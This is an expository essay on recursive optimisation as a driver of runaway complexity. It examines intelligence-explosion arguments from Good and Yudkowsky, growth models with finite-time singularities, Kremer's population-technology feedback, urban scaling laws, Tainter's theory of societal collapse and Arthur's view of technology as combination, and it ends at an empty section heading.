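# Recursive Optimisation as a Driver of Runaway Complexity

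## What recursive optimisation is and when it accelerates

Recursive optimisation is a process whose improvements also improve the means of making further improvements. For example, a smith who finds a better way of making hammers might use some of them to build a better forge, which then produces even better hammers or produces them sooner. Machine tools developed in roughly this way. Engineers used lathes and milling machines to cut parts for other machine tools, and reached a precision that hand work could not match. By contrast, a carpenter with a better hammer drives nails faster, but this does not help anyone make the next hammer.

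Recursive optimisation always contains a feedback loop, in which a system's output later becomes an input to the same system, but many feedback loops involve no recursive optimisation. Interest on a savings account, for example, goes back into the account and earns more interest, yet nothing in this loop improves the way the account earns money. If the rate is five per cent a year, it stays at five per cent however large the balance grows.

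Some forecasters think that recursive optimisation drives runaway growth in complexity. They see feedback loops in technology and in coordination, which is how people, firms and machines divide work, share results and align their actions. AI research is the loop that worries them most, because AI systems now help to build better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. They think it could end in an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability.

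That forecast combines three claims, and some could easily be true without the others. The speed claim is that the loops get faster over time. The complexity claim is that the systems gain more parts, more kinds of parts and more dependencies among them. The autonomy claim is that the systems do more and more without a person choosing, checking or correcting the steps.

### Where the idea came from

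In December 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured at the University of Illinois on machines that build other machines. He began with a puzzle. Living things descend from much simpler ancestors, yet a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. It seems that it has to be, since it must contain a complete description of the product as well as rules for putting it together. By this reasoning, each generation should be simpler than its parent.

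Von Neumann's solution was to propose a critical size. Below it, he argued, building is "degenerative": every machine produces something less complex than itself. Above it, a machine can build others as complex as itself or more so, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the critical number of parts was in the millions, for machines assembled from a dozen or two kinds of simple component, but admitted that he had no good estimate. The university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* point out that he considered self-copying alone trivial, since crystals copy themselves without growing more complex. His argument addresses whether complexity can rise from one generation to the next, but not how quickly, because it does not include time.

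Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed a practical version of the loop. His report *Augmenting Human Intellect* described a laboratory that would develop computer aids for people who solve hard problems. People would make all the decisions, with machines assisting them. The report recommended equipping computer programmers first, and most of its nine reasons were mundane, such as that a programmer's effectiveness is fairly easy to measure because a program either works or does not. The ninth reason was that the laboratory's own progress depended on programming, so better tools for programmers would speed up the work of making better tools. The researchers, in his words, "are developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong". Engelbart used separate terms for the tools the laboratory was developing and the tools it was using, because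 he expected readers to confuse them. He later recalled that this feedback was the first thing he called "bootstrapping".

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, took people out of the design work. His argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
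2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each of those machines could design a better one in turn.
5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the fourth step implicit. In that step, the first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.

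The argument has a gap between its fourth and fifth steps. The first ultraintelligent machine might score 100 on some scale of ability and design a successor that scores 110. That successor might design one that scores 115, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine would then design a better one, but none would ever reach 120. This series satisfies everything Good stated up to the fourth step, yet there is no explosion. He needed a further premise, that the growing difficulty of the next improvement does not outweigh the benefit of the last one.

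Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise the same objection to the word "unquestionably" in Good's conclusion. An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input holds up the loop. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from Good's paragraph, also argued that the outcome depends on the return on reinvested intelligence, meaning how much more ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He described this as an open problem.

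Good had considered what might stop the process. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) asked whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and called it "odds on" that it did not, but he offered little to support this. His forecasts of dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and in a later line in the collection of his remarks at organism.earth, he rated its arrival within the twentieth century as more probable than not. These misses count against his sense of how soon people would build such a machine, but they have no bearing on what would happen once somebody did.

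Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essays distinguish the object level, the things a process improves, from the meta level, the process that does the improving. Natural selection produced cats, whose anatomy is far more intricate than the cycle of mutation and selection behind it, but cats did not change how natural selection works. Sexual reproduction did change it, though he considered such events very rare. He described human science as similar, because discoveries lead to further discoveries while the brains that make them have much the same design as those of the first farmers.

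An AI that could rewrite its own design could change every part of its optimiser, and Yudkowsky expected this to be a sharp break with the past. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), he predicted that a capable improving process turned on itself would either flatline or "FOOM", his word for an explosive take-off, and that progress on anything like a human scale was extremely unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson, who regularly debated him, doubted that the new self-improvement loop differed so much from earlier ones.

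The hammer belongs to the object level and the forge to the meta level, but most real improvements don't fit neatly into either. Writing and scientific method changed how people think, so they changed the optimiser to some extent, though Yudkowsky judged their effect shallow compared with the brain itself. It therefore makes more sense to ask how strongly an improvement feeds back into the optimiser than whether it does.

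### A growth equation with three regimes

The usual way to put a number on that strength is a short differential equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of whatever the loop improves, such as the efficiency of a technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p measures how strongly the level of A speeds its own growth. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, which is about 1.4 when p is 0.5, 2 when p is 1, and about 2.8 when p is 1.5.

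The speed claim is about A's percentage growth rate, which is its speed divided by its level, or kA^(p−1). If p is below 1, A keeps growing, but the growth rate falls as A rises. If p is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially, like the savings account. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and growth is faster than exponential.

If A = 1 and k = 1 at the start, all three kinds of loop begin with the same level and growth rate.

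| Growth exponent p | A at time t | At time 1 | At time 1.9 | Growth rate at time 1.9, per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.8 | 51% |
| 1 | e^t | 2.72 | 6.7 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 | 2,000% |

At time 1 the loops are fairly close together, and someone with a few noisy measurements could mistake one for another. By time 1.9 the third is far ahead of the others. It reaches 40,000 at time 1.99, and at time 2 its formula divides by zero and A becomes infinite.

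With p at 1.5, A reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes only about 71 per cent as long as the one before. A takes about 0.59 units of time to double from 1 to 2, then 0.41 to reach 4 and 0.29 to reach 8, and the infinite series of doublings takes two units in total. With p at 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units. With p at 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before (0.83, 1.17, 1.66 and so on).

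A model has a finite-time singularity when a quantity in it becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen to a real quantity. Like physicists, he treats the singularity as a sign of where the model must stop being true, whether because A reaches a limit or because some delay in the loop does not shrink. To reach the singularity, a real loop would need its generation time, the time one full turn takes, to fall towards zero. The curve might still describe much of the growth before that point, as an exponential curve describes the early spread of an animal population that later runs out of room.

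An intelligence explosion therefore need not involve infinite capabilities, although usage varies. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for cases where capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Good used "explosive" more loosely, to mean progress far faster than any science had seen before. A loop could meet his definition for a few years and then level off.

The equation also casts doubt on Yudkowsky's view that a loop is likely to either flatline or take off. With p at 0.5, the loop reaches 100 at time 18 and 10,000 at time 198, and it keeps growing for ever while its percentage growth rate falls. Every value of p between 0 and 1 gives this general kind of growth, which is a wide range to dismiss as unlikely. The equation does support him on exactly exponential growth, which economists call a knife-edge case because it requires p to be exactly 1, and even 0.98 or 1.03 would not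 produce it. So when a real technology grows at a steady percentage rate for decades, it is worth looking for something outside the loop that keeps the rate up. Very often, people kept putting in more money and more researchers.

This is why acceleration alone is little evidence of a strong loop. A company that doubles its research staff every year may well progress faster and faster, even if none of its discoveries help with the next one. The stronger claim is that acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that the rate of growth keeps rising even when outside inputs, such as human labour and computing hardware, stay fixed. In the equation, k includes those inputs, so a rising k can make a weak loop look like a strong one.

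### Why the links in a loop multiply

Real loops have several links, and researchers can rarely measure p directly. Instead, they measure the elasticity of each link, which is the percentage change in its output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs held constant. If a one per cent increase in fertiliser raises a harvest by 0.3 per cent, the elasticity of the harvest with respect to fertiliser is 0.3. For a power law, the elasticity is the exponent, so p is the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A.

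In the AI loop that Cunningham and colleagues analyse, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. Better algorithms produce more capable AI models, which then help to find further algorithmic improvements faster.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a one per cent gain in capability speeds up algorithmic research by 0.8 per cent. The one per cent gain in efficiency then speeds up research by 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 per cent. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, 0.4. Adding them would give 1.3 and wrongly suggest explosive growth. A weak link lowers the whole product, and a link with an elasticity of zero breaks the loop however strong the others are.

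Separate routes from A back to its own growth add up. Besides the route through AI models, the state of the algorithms affects further progress directly, because past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues show that self-sustaining acceleration requires the total over all routes to exceed 1. If the direct route contributes 0.3, the total in the example is 0.7, and the growth rate declines when inputs are fixed. If AI models became much more useful to researchers and the second link rose from 0.8 to 1.5, the total would be 0.3 + 0.75, or 1.05, which is just above 1.

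The arithmetic can now include the premise missing from Good's argument. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, the direct route's strength becomes negative. If it is −0.5, even an AI route with a strength of 1.2 brings the total to only 0.7, which is too low for acceleration. Evidence from older industries gives little reason to expect the direct route to cause acceleration on its own. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on sectors from agriculture to semiconductors that puts the direct route's elasticity well below 1, so steady progress in those sectors has needed ever more research effort. For AI, their rough calculation from September 2026 puts the combined loops below the threshold, though they are strengthening.

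Elasticities also change over time. AI agents might speed up research a great deal at first but add little after that, because the parts they cannot do, such as choosing which questions are worth pursuing, become the bottleneck. A total above 1 today could therefore produce a spurt, possibly a large one, rather than an explosion.

### Why speed, complexity and autonomy need separate measures

Whether improvement is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on a player's odds of winning, and the same programs improved exponentially on that measure. So p looks like 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the odds-based scale. Anyone claiming that a loop is accelerating has to specify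 the scale, and preferably give a reason for choosing it.

Complexity is even harder to define. Von Neumann conceded that nobody knew what "complication" was or how to measure it. He used the number of parts as a crude measure, but said he really cared about how difficult and involved a thing's operations could be. The number of parts can fall while the difficulty of the operations rises. An engineer who replaces a mechanism of forty parts with one of ten may get a machine that does more, costs less and is quicker to build. If that machine is used in its own production, the loop speeds up while the number of parts falls.

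Growing complexity can also slow improvement. In a note to his 1962 essay, Good wondered whether a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, would run into organisational problems it could not overcome, as businesses and countries do when they grow too large. He preferred other explanations for the limits of human brains, however. Ord lists strain from growing size or complexity among the things that could halt an intelligence explosion, possibly well before the system approaches the best that is physically possible. If they are right to worry, rising complexity might end a period of acceleration, so it should not count as evidence that the acceleration will continue.

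Autonomy is even less closely linked to speed. Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and he includes loops whose gains quickly die out. Engelbart's laboratory could in principle have accelerated with people making every decision, while a fully automatic loop with a total elasticity of 0.7 would slow down. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish work that AI could do from work that it does. They consider AI able to take over research if it makes advances at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, but they note that people might keep their jobs because of regulation or slow adoption.

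It also matters whether the autonomy belongs to a system's parts or to the whole system. Von Neumann thought that organisms survive so many errors partly because their parts can reorganise themselves and take control in an emergency. But he also thought that parts this independent can stop cooperating and become antagonistic. A system might therefore need less and less outside direction while its parts become harder to hold together. Good worried about direction from outside. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations drop this proviso, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes the sentence in full.

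## World population, technology and cities

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. The curve they fitted to nearly two thousand years of world population estimates went to infinity on that date. The paper was partly a joke, but also an early attempt to measure a loop in which people improve the conditions that produce more people. The curve stayed fairly close to the real population for about thirty years after publication.

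The formula is:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people alive and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that N is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Population doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. If A is population in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, then p is about 2.

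The three engineers chose the formula's numbers to best fit 24 estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. The exact day is less reliable. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The engineers' paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

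Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that human population growth accelerates because people cooperate. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so each fly does worse as their number rises, and the population levels off. People can communicate, which in this account lets them form coalitions until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population makes a more capable coalition, which raises productivity, their term for births minus deaths per head. They called this effect of numbers "weak", but their own fit made productivity almost exactly proportional to population, which is a strong effect.

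| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.1 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The actual figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and the last two are United Nations figures republished by Statistics Times. For three decades the real population was slightly above the formula's value. On the UN's projections, it had reached about 8.33 billion by 13 November 2026.

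The population growth rate refutes the forecast, even though the margin of error for its date runs to 2032. According to Statistics Times, growth peaked at 2.28 per cent in 1963 and has since fallen to 0.83 per cent, whereas the formula implied a rate above 100 per cent a year by the start of 2026.

### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

The engineers had assumed that numbers help without saying much about how. Michael Kremer, an economist, built the missing model from two old ideas.

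One assumption of Kremer's model is Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits population. Output is A × N^α, where A is the level of technology, N is population and α is a number below 1. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the last, and income per head falls as population grows. Population grows when income per head is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore raises income only briefly, because more children survive and the population grows until income falls back to that level. If α is two-thirds, a one per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about three per cent more people.

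The other idea is that more people produce more inventions. Inventing a plough takes the same effort no matter how many farmers copy it. If each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. So the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

Population grows in step with technology, and technology grows at a rate proportional to population, so population's growth rate is proportional to its size. This relationship produces von Foerster's hyperbola and gives an economic reason for it.

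Independent evidence supports the Malthusian half. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before the industrial era and found that better land and earlier technological progress had made populations denser but not noticeably richer.

Kremer also considered a more general version, in which existing technology can make the next invention easier or harder to find. By combining the long-run population record with modern growth rates, he estimated that a one per cent rise in technology speeds up invention by 0.4 per cent directly, and that a one per cent rise in population speeds it up by 1.2 per cent. Strengths multiply along a route and add across routes, so the route through people has a strength of 3 × 1.2, or 3.6, and the direct route brings the total to 4, far above the threshold of 1. (For population rather than technology, the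 exponent is 2, because the two quantities are on different scales.) Without the route through people, only 0.4 remains, which is too weak even for exponential growth.

The estimates are rough, since Kremer chose round values for some of the inputs. But he had a good argument that technology could not have accelerated on its own. If population played no part, the direct route would need a strength of about 4 to match the historical record. Technology's growth rate should then have risen eightfold when technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but nothing near that increase occurred.

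### Two tests of the model

Kremer's first test used world population estimates from one million BC to 1990. He compared the population at the start of each of 37 periods with the growth rate that followed. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year, and growth was near zero when population was near zero, as expected under the model. When he estimated the exponent from the data, the growth rate rose with population to a power between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960. Since p is one more than this power, it lies between 1.9 and 2.4.

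Much of this record is guesswork, especially before 200 BC, where it relies on archaeology and anthropology. Kremer pointed out that random errors should hide the pattern rather than create it. If historians underestimate the population in one period, the growth that follows will look too fast, so small populations will seem to grow faster than they did. Systematic errors would be worse, and the people who compiled the numbers may have introduced them by having a theory in mind. Kremer thought his main source, the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, leaned towards a different theory from his, in which population grows quickly after each major invention and then levels off.

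The second test compares isolated regions, so it doesn't need a long series of growth rates. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between the world's inhabited regions. For most of the next eleven thousand years, people in the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania had almost no contact with one another. If population drives invention, the largest region should have advanced fastest. Kremer set the pace of invention in his simple model to match the Old World's population density in 1500, then calculated the density the model implied for the other regions in that year.

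| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology levels followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and tools with handles. Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a much smaller island nearby, died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if population had no effect, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

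This is suggestive, but there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. For example, the Old World had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could explain its lead equally well. The numbers also don't fit the model well. The Americas had more than six times the density the model implied, and Kremer needed a pace of invention for this comparison more than six times the one in his world regressions. He suggested that errors in the early population estimates and differences in land quality might account for some of the gap.

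Pacific islands make a better test because there are more of them. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* reports that, around the time of early European contact, islands with small populations had less complicated marine tools. Two earlier systematic tests found no such link, but they used mainland groups and had no data on contact between them. A small group that trades with its neighbours can borrow their inventions. The relevant population is the people who share ideas, which is closer to von Foerster's coalition than to a headcount.

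### How the loop broke

The simple version of Kremer's model assumes that population adjusts instantly to technology. In reality, there is a limit to how fast people can have children. As the feedback between population and technology speeds up, technology eventually improves faster than population can keep up, and for the first time income per head keeps rising.

At low incomes, extra income leads to faster population growth, mostly because fewer people die. At higher incomes the effect reverses, and population growth slows even though technology is still improving. Kremer listed several explanations from earlier work: parents with higher wages give up more pay when they spend time raising children, parents invest in education, and women's time in particular becomes more valuable. Demographers call the shift from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition.

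It breaks the loop at the link from technology to people, so new ideas no longer make the population grow, even though a larger population still produces more ideas. In the arithmetic above, the route worth 3.6 drops to zero or below.

A second limit would have applied even if families had gone on wanting many children. A singularity requires the loop's generation time to shrink towards zero, but in this loop each generation has to grow up before it can invent things or have children of its own. No technology so far has cut that time to under a year, so population could never have doubled every few months as the formula required.

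Von Foerster and his colleagues saw that growth would have to stop, and proposed a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to hold population steady. It would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level and bring the average family down to just over two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned heavy taxes on large families as one option.

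Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the birth rate today is roughly half what it was in 1960, and INED's *All countries* gives a UN figure of 2.2 children per woman. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper, because von Foerster and his co-authors thought society would have to reduce births deliberately. Some governments did impose limits, China's above all, but most of the fall came from the separate decisions of hundreds of millions of families.

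Why families made this choice is less clear than Kremer's model suggests. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes an abstract by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who fitted a model to 236 countries since 1950. They think humanity is now probably below replacement fertility, the level at which each generation replaces itself. The fall in fertility has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, and none of the usual explanations accounts for this pattern. Rising income may have started the decline, but it can't fully explain it. Either way, the link no longer holds, and there is little sign of it returning. The United Nations (2024) expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

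*1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes that year as the one when the singularity was cancelled. Alexander suggests that AI could revive the loop, because a richer world could use money to create more researchers without needing more births, and copying software takes far less time than raising a child.

### One curve or several jumps

Researchers can also look for the loop in world output, which depends on how much each person produces as well as how many people there are. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product reaching back to 10,000 BC or earlier. He used a process with random shocks rather than a smooth curve, so a plague or an unusually good century could change the later path of output. The fitted model gives a spread of possible outcomes from each starting point, which can be used to judge whether a particular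 century was surprising.

In Roodman (2026), most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. The model also makes an explosion to infinite output almost inevitable, with a median year of 2047. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman wrote that he found this implausible, but not enough to reject the method. When the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up, the infinities disappear and an explosion can lead to an implosion. He took the result as evidence that the world economy tends towards instability over the long term, with a wide range of possible futures.

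However, the model fits the recent past poorly. Growth rates in the industrial countries have been fairly steady for a century or more, whereas under hyperbolic growth they would have risen. The broken link between output and population explains this well. If growth needs ever more researchers, and extra output no longer produces extra people, there is no reason to expect further acceleration. A model whose only variable is total output cannot represent the break in this link.

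Ben Garfinkel raised a more basic objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), arguing that estimates of growth before the modern era are too unreliable to show steady acceleration. The same estimates could reflect a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution, with no general tendency to speed up in between. Robin Hanson had proposed a similar pattern in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), in which the hunting economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900, and the industrial economy every 15.

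Long-run output series can't settle the matter, because before 1800 they are largely derived from population estimates. DeLong (1998), for instance, built his series on Kremer's population figures. In a copy of the paper on Equitable Growth, he warns that rough agreement between estimates does not make them correct.

Kremer's own table partly supports the sceptics. It implies that population grew by about 0.12 per cent a year in the first millennium BC, 0.04 per cent in the first millennium AD, and 0.09 per cent between 1000 and 1500. Each period began with more people than the one before, so the growth rate should have risen each time, yet it was lower between 1000 and 1500 than in the first millennium BC. Wars and plagues explain part of this. Kremer also reported finding a break around 1800 when he left out the decades after 1960, but not with the full sample.

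The two readings lead to different forecasts. If growth follows one curve, that curve goes to infinity at a particular date, and Roodman's method is a reasonable way to estimate it. If growth came in jumps, the record has at most two or three of them, hardly enough to predict the timing or size of the next. The data show that growth is far faster now than ten thousand years ago, but they are much weaker evidence that it accelerated through continuous feedback.

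### Cities as a coordination loop

The data on cities are much better, and we can use them to test the part of von Foerster's argument about communication. People who live close together can find specialised work, share equipment and copy one another's ideas. If this makes each of them more productive, the city can support more people, who make everyone more productive again.

Luís Bettencourt, José Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, measured how a city's totals change with its size. They used the equation

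Y = Y₀N^β

where N is the city's population, Y is a total such as wages or patents, and Y₀ is a constant. The exponent β is an elasticity. When it is 1, a city twice as large has twice as much of the thing in question. Above 1 it has more than twice as much, so the amount per person is higher.

| Quantity | Exponent β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents (US) | 1.27 | +21% |
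| Serious crimes (US) | 1.16 | +12% |
| Total wages (US) | 1.12 | +9% |
| Housing (US) | 1.00 | none |
| Road surface (Germany) | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations (US) | 0.77 | −15% |

Quantities that depend on contact between people, including harmful ones such as crime and the spread of disease, tend to have exponents above 1. Infrastructure has exponents below 1 because more people share each road and cable in larger cities. Bettencourt later derived exponents of about 7/6 and 5/6 for the two groups from how people move and meet within a street network, in *The Origins of Scaling in Cities* (2013).

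To turn these measurements into a theory of growth, the 2007 paper assumes that a city spends its output on two things, looking after its present population and adding to it:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

R is the amount of resources needed to maintain one person for a unit of time, and E is the amount needed to add one. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually uses all the city's resources and the city settles at a maximum size. If β is above 1 and the city is big enough to cover its upkeep, growth accelerates until the population becomes infinite at a definite date.

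No city can do that. Either resources run short and the city shrinks, or an innovation changes the constants and the process starts again from a larger population. A larger city reaches its next singularity sooner. When upkeep is small compared with output, the time to the singularity is proportional to N^(1−β), so a city that is ten times larger has about 24 per cent less time with the wage exponent of 1.12, and 46 per cent less with the patent exponent of 1.27. Major innovations must therefore arrive at ever shorter intervals to avoid a crisis. Bettencourt and colleagues saw successively shorter bursts of accelerating growth in the history of New York.

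Going from the measured exponents to the shrinking intervals is a large step that relies on the growth model. The measurements compare different cities in the same year, so they do not show what happens to one city as it grows. Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy (2018), in *From Global Scaling to the Dynamics of Individual Cities*, followed traffic delays in about a hundred American cities over three decades. Individual cities took different paths, which the cross-sectional exponent did not describe. Cities also grow mainly by drawing people from outside, often at the expense of other places, so even a strong loop within cities need not speed up growth worldwide.

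Researchers also disagree about the exponents, which depend on where a city's boundary is drawn. A tight boundary around the built-up core includes the offices but misses many of the commuters who work in them, while a wide one takes in farms and villages. In *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute, Erez Hatna and colleagues redrew the cities of England and Wales thousands of times, using different thresholds for population density and commuting. Most quantities stayed close to β = 1 under every definition, but where the exponent did differ from 1, it varied a good deal. In *Scaling: Lost in the Smog* (2014), Rémi Louf and Marc Barthelemy found that American carbon dioxide emissions per person could either rise or fall with city size, depending on the boundary.

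Defenders of urban scaling reply that most of these boundaries are wrong. The theory concerns people who can meet and work together, so a city's boundary should cover a whole labour market. This is a fair point about the theory, but the English and Welsh results did not show the expected pattern even with boundaries based on commuting.

Even with good boundaries, the shape of the curve is uncertain. Cosma Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, found that in American metropolitan areas, output per person fits a logarithm of population about as well as a power law. The two curves are nearly the same over the range of real cities, but they lead to very different forecasts. Ord shows that growth proportional to A log A is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. So if Shalizi's logarithm is right, the growth model no longer has a singularity, and the argument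 for ever more frequent innovations fails. Shalizi also found that a city's mix of industries explained its output better than its size did.

### Whether added complexity keeps paying

Bigger settlements need more administration, which uses resources that the scaling exponents for wages and patents don't measure. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter made this use of resources central to *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He defined complexity as the number of parts in a society, the variety of its specialised roles and the arrangements that hold them together. He argued that societies add complexity to solve problems. They appoint officials, raise armies, dig canals and keep records, all of which require food, labour and energy.

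The first such steps usually achieve a lot for the resources they use, because people choose the easiest and most effective solutions first. Later steps take more resources and achieve less. Eventually a society may need a larger bureaucracy and higher taxes just to maintain itself, leaving little in reserve for a bad harvest or an invasion. Some of its members may then be better off if the system breaks up. Tainter called such a rapid loss of complexity a collapse.

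Rome was Tainter's main example of a society in which extra complexity still added capacity, but eventually less than it used up. Early conquests paid for themselves with plunder and new taxpayers. Once no profitable neighbours were left to conquer, the empire had to defend long frontiers out of its yearly income. Emperors put less and less silver in the coinage. After the crises of the third century, they enlarged the army and the administration and raised taxes to pay for them, until some peasants abandoned their land. Tainter thought that a new source of energy could postpone the problem, much as innovation postpones collapse in Bettencourt's model of cities.

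Case studies like this don't show how typical Rome was. Peter Turchin and a large group of historians and archaeologists have tried to answer such questions with Seshat, a databank that records the same features for many past societies. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity that structures global variation in human social organization* (Turchin, Thomas Currie and colleagues, 2018) analysed 51 variables for 414 societies from 30 regions over the past ten thousand years. It combined them into nine measures, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, infrastructure, writing and money. These measures were so closely correlated that a single scale captured about three-quarters of the variation.

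That gives complexity a usable measure, which von Neumann said nobody had, and lets researchers look for feedback between complexity's parts. In *Scale and Information-Processing Thresholds in Holocene Social Evolution*, Jaeweon Shin, Michael Price and colleagues (2020) found that societies in the data mostly grew larger first, then developed better ways to handle information and exchange, such as writing and money, and then grew larger again. This looks like recursive optimisation in coordination, since growth seems to stall until a society acquires the tools to manage its present size, and those tools then allow further growth.

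Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer (2024), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, lined up the histories of 23 regions and found that one S-shaped curve fitted them well. Social complexity rose for roughly 2,500 years and then levelled off, which does not look like a runaway process. Tainter would expect a slowdown, but part of it may come from how the Seshat database measures complexity. Many of its variables record whether a society has something, such as a written script or a professional army, so a society that has them all cannot score any higher.

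The databank also does not record what a society gained from each new layer of officials, which is the subject of Tainter's theory. It is better suited to studying what made complexity rise. *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (Turchin, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 possible causes and found the strongest support for more productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. On this evidence, much of the pressure to become more complex came from outside a society. A society whose neighbours had cavalry might need a bigger state to survive, even if the extra complexity left its people no better off.

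The most direct evidence on collapse comes from *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (Marten Scheffer, Egbert van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which applies the statistics of human mortality to hundreds of premodern states. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. The paper lists growing complexity among the possible explanations, along with inequality, environmental damage and rulers who took too much.

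## New technologies built from older ones

Tainter's extra officials took food and labour from their society every year. A new tool also takes labour to make, but it may become part of later tools that its inventor never thought of. In *The nature of technology*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2009) built a theory of technology on this possibility. He described technologies as assemblies of components that are themselves technologies, and new technologies as combinations of existing ones, so each invention adds to the parts available for later ones.

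Radio is one of his examples. In 1912 engineers combined the triode valve with other circuit parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made it possible to build an oscillator, which generates pure waves, and the two helped to make a mixer, which shifts a signal's frequency. These parts let engineers build continuous-wave transmitters and receivers, and broadcasting followed.

In Kremer's loop, technology fed back into invention mainly through population growth, and the demographic transition broke that link. Arthur's loop runs directly from technology to more technology. If this loop is strong enough, growth could keep accelerating even if the population stops growing.

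### Evolving an adder from one logic gate

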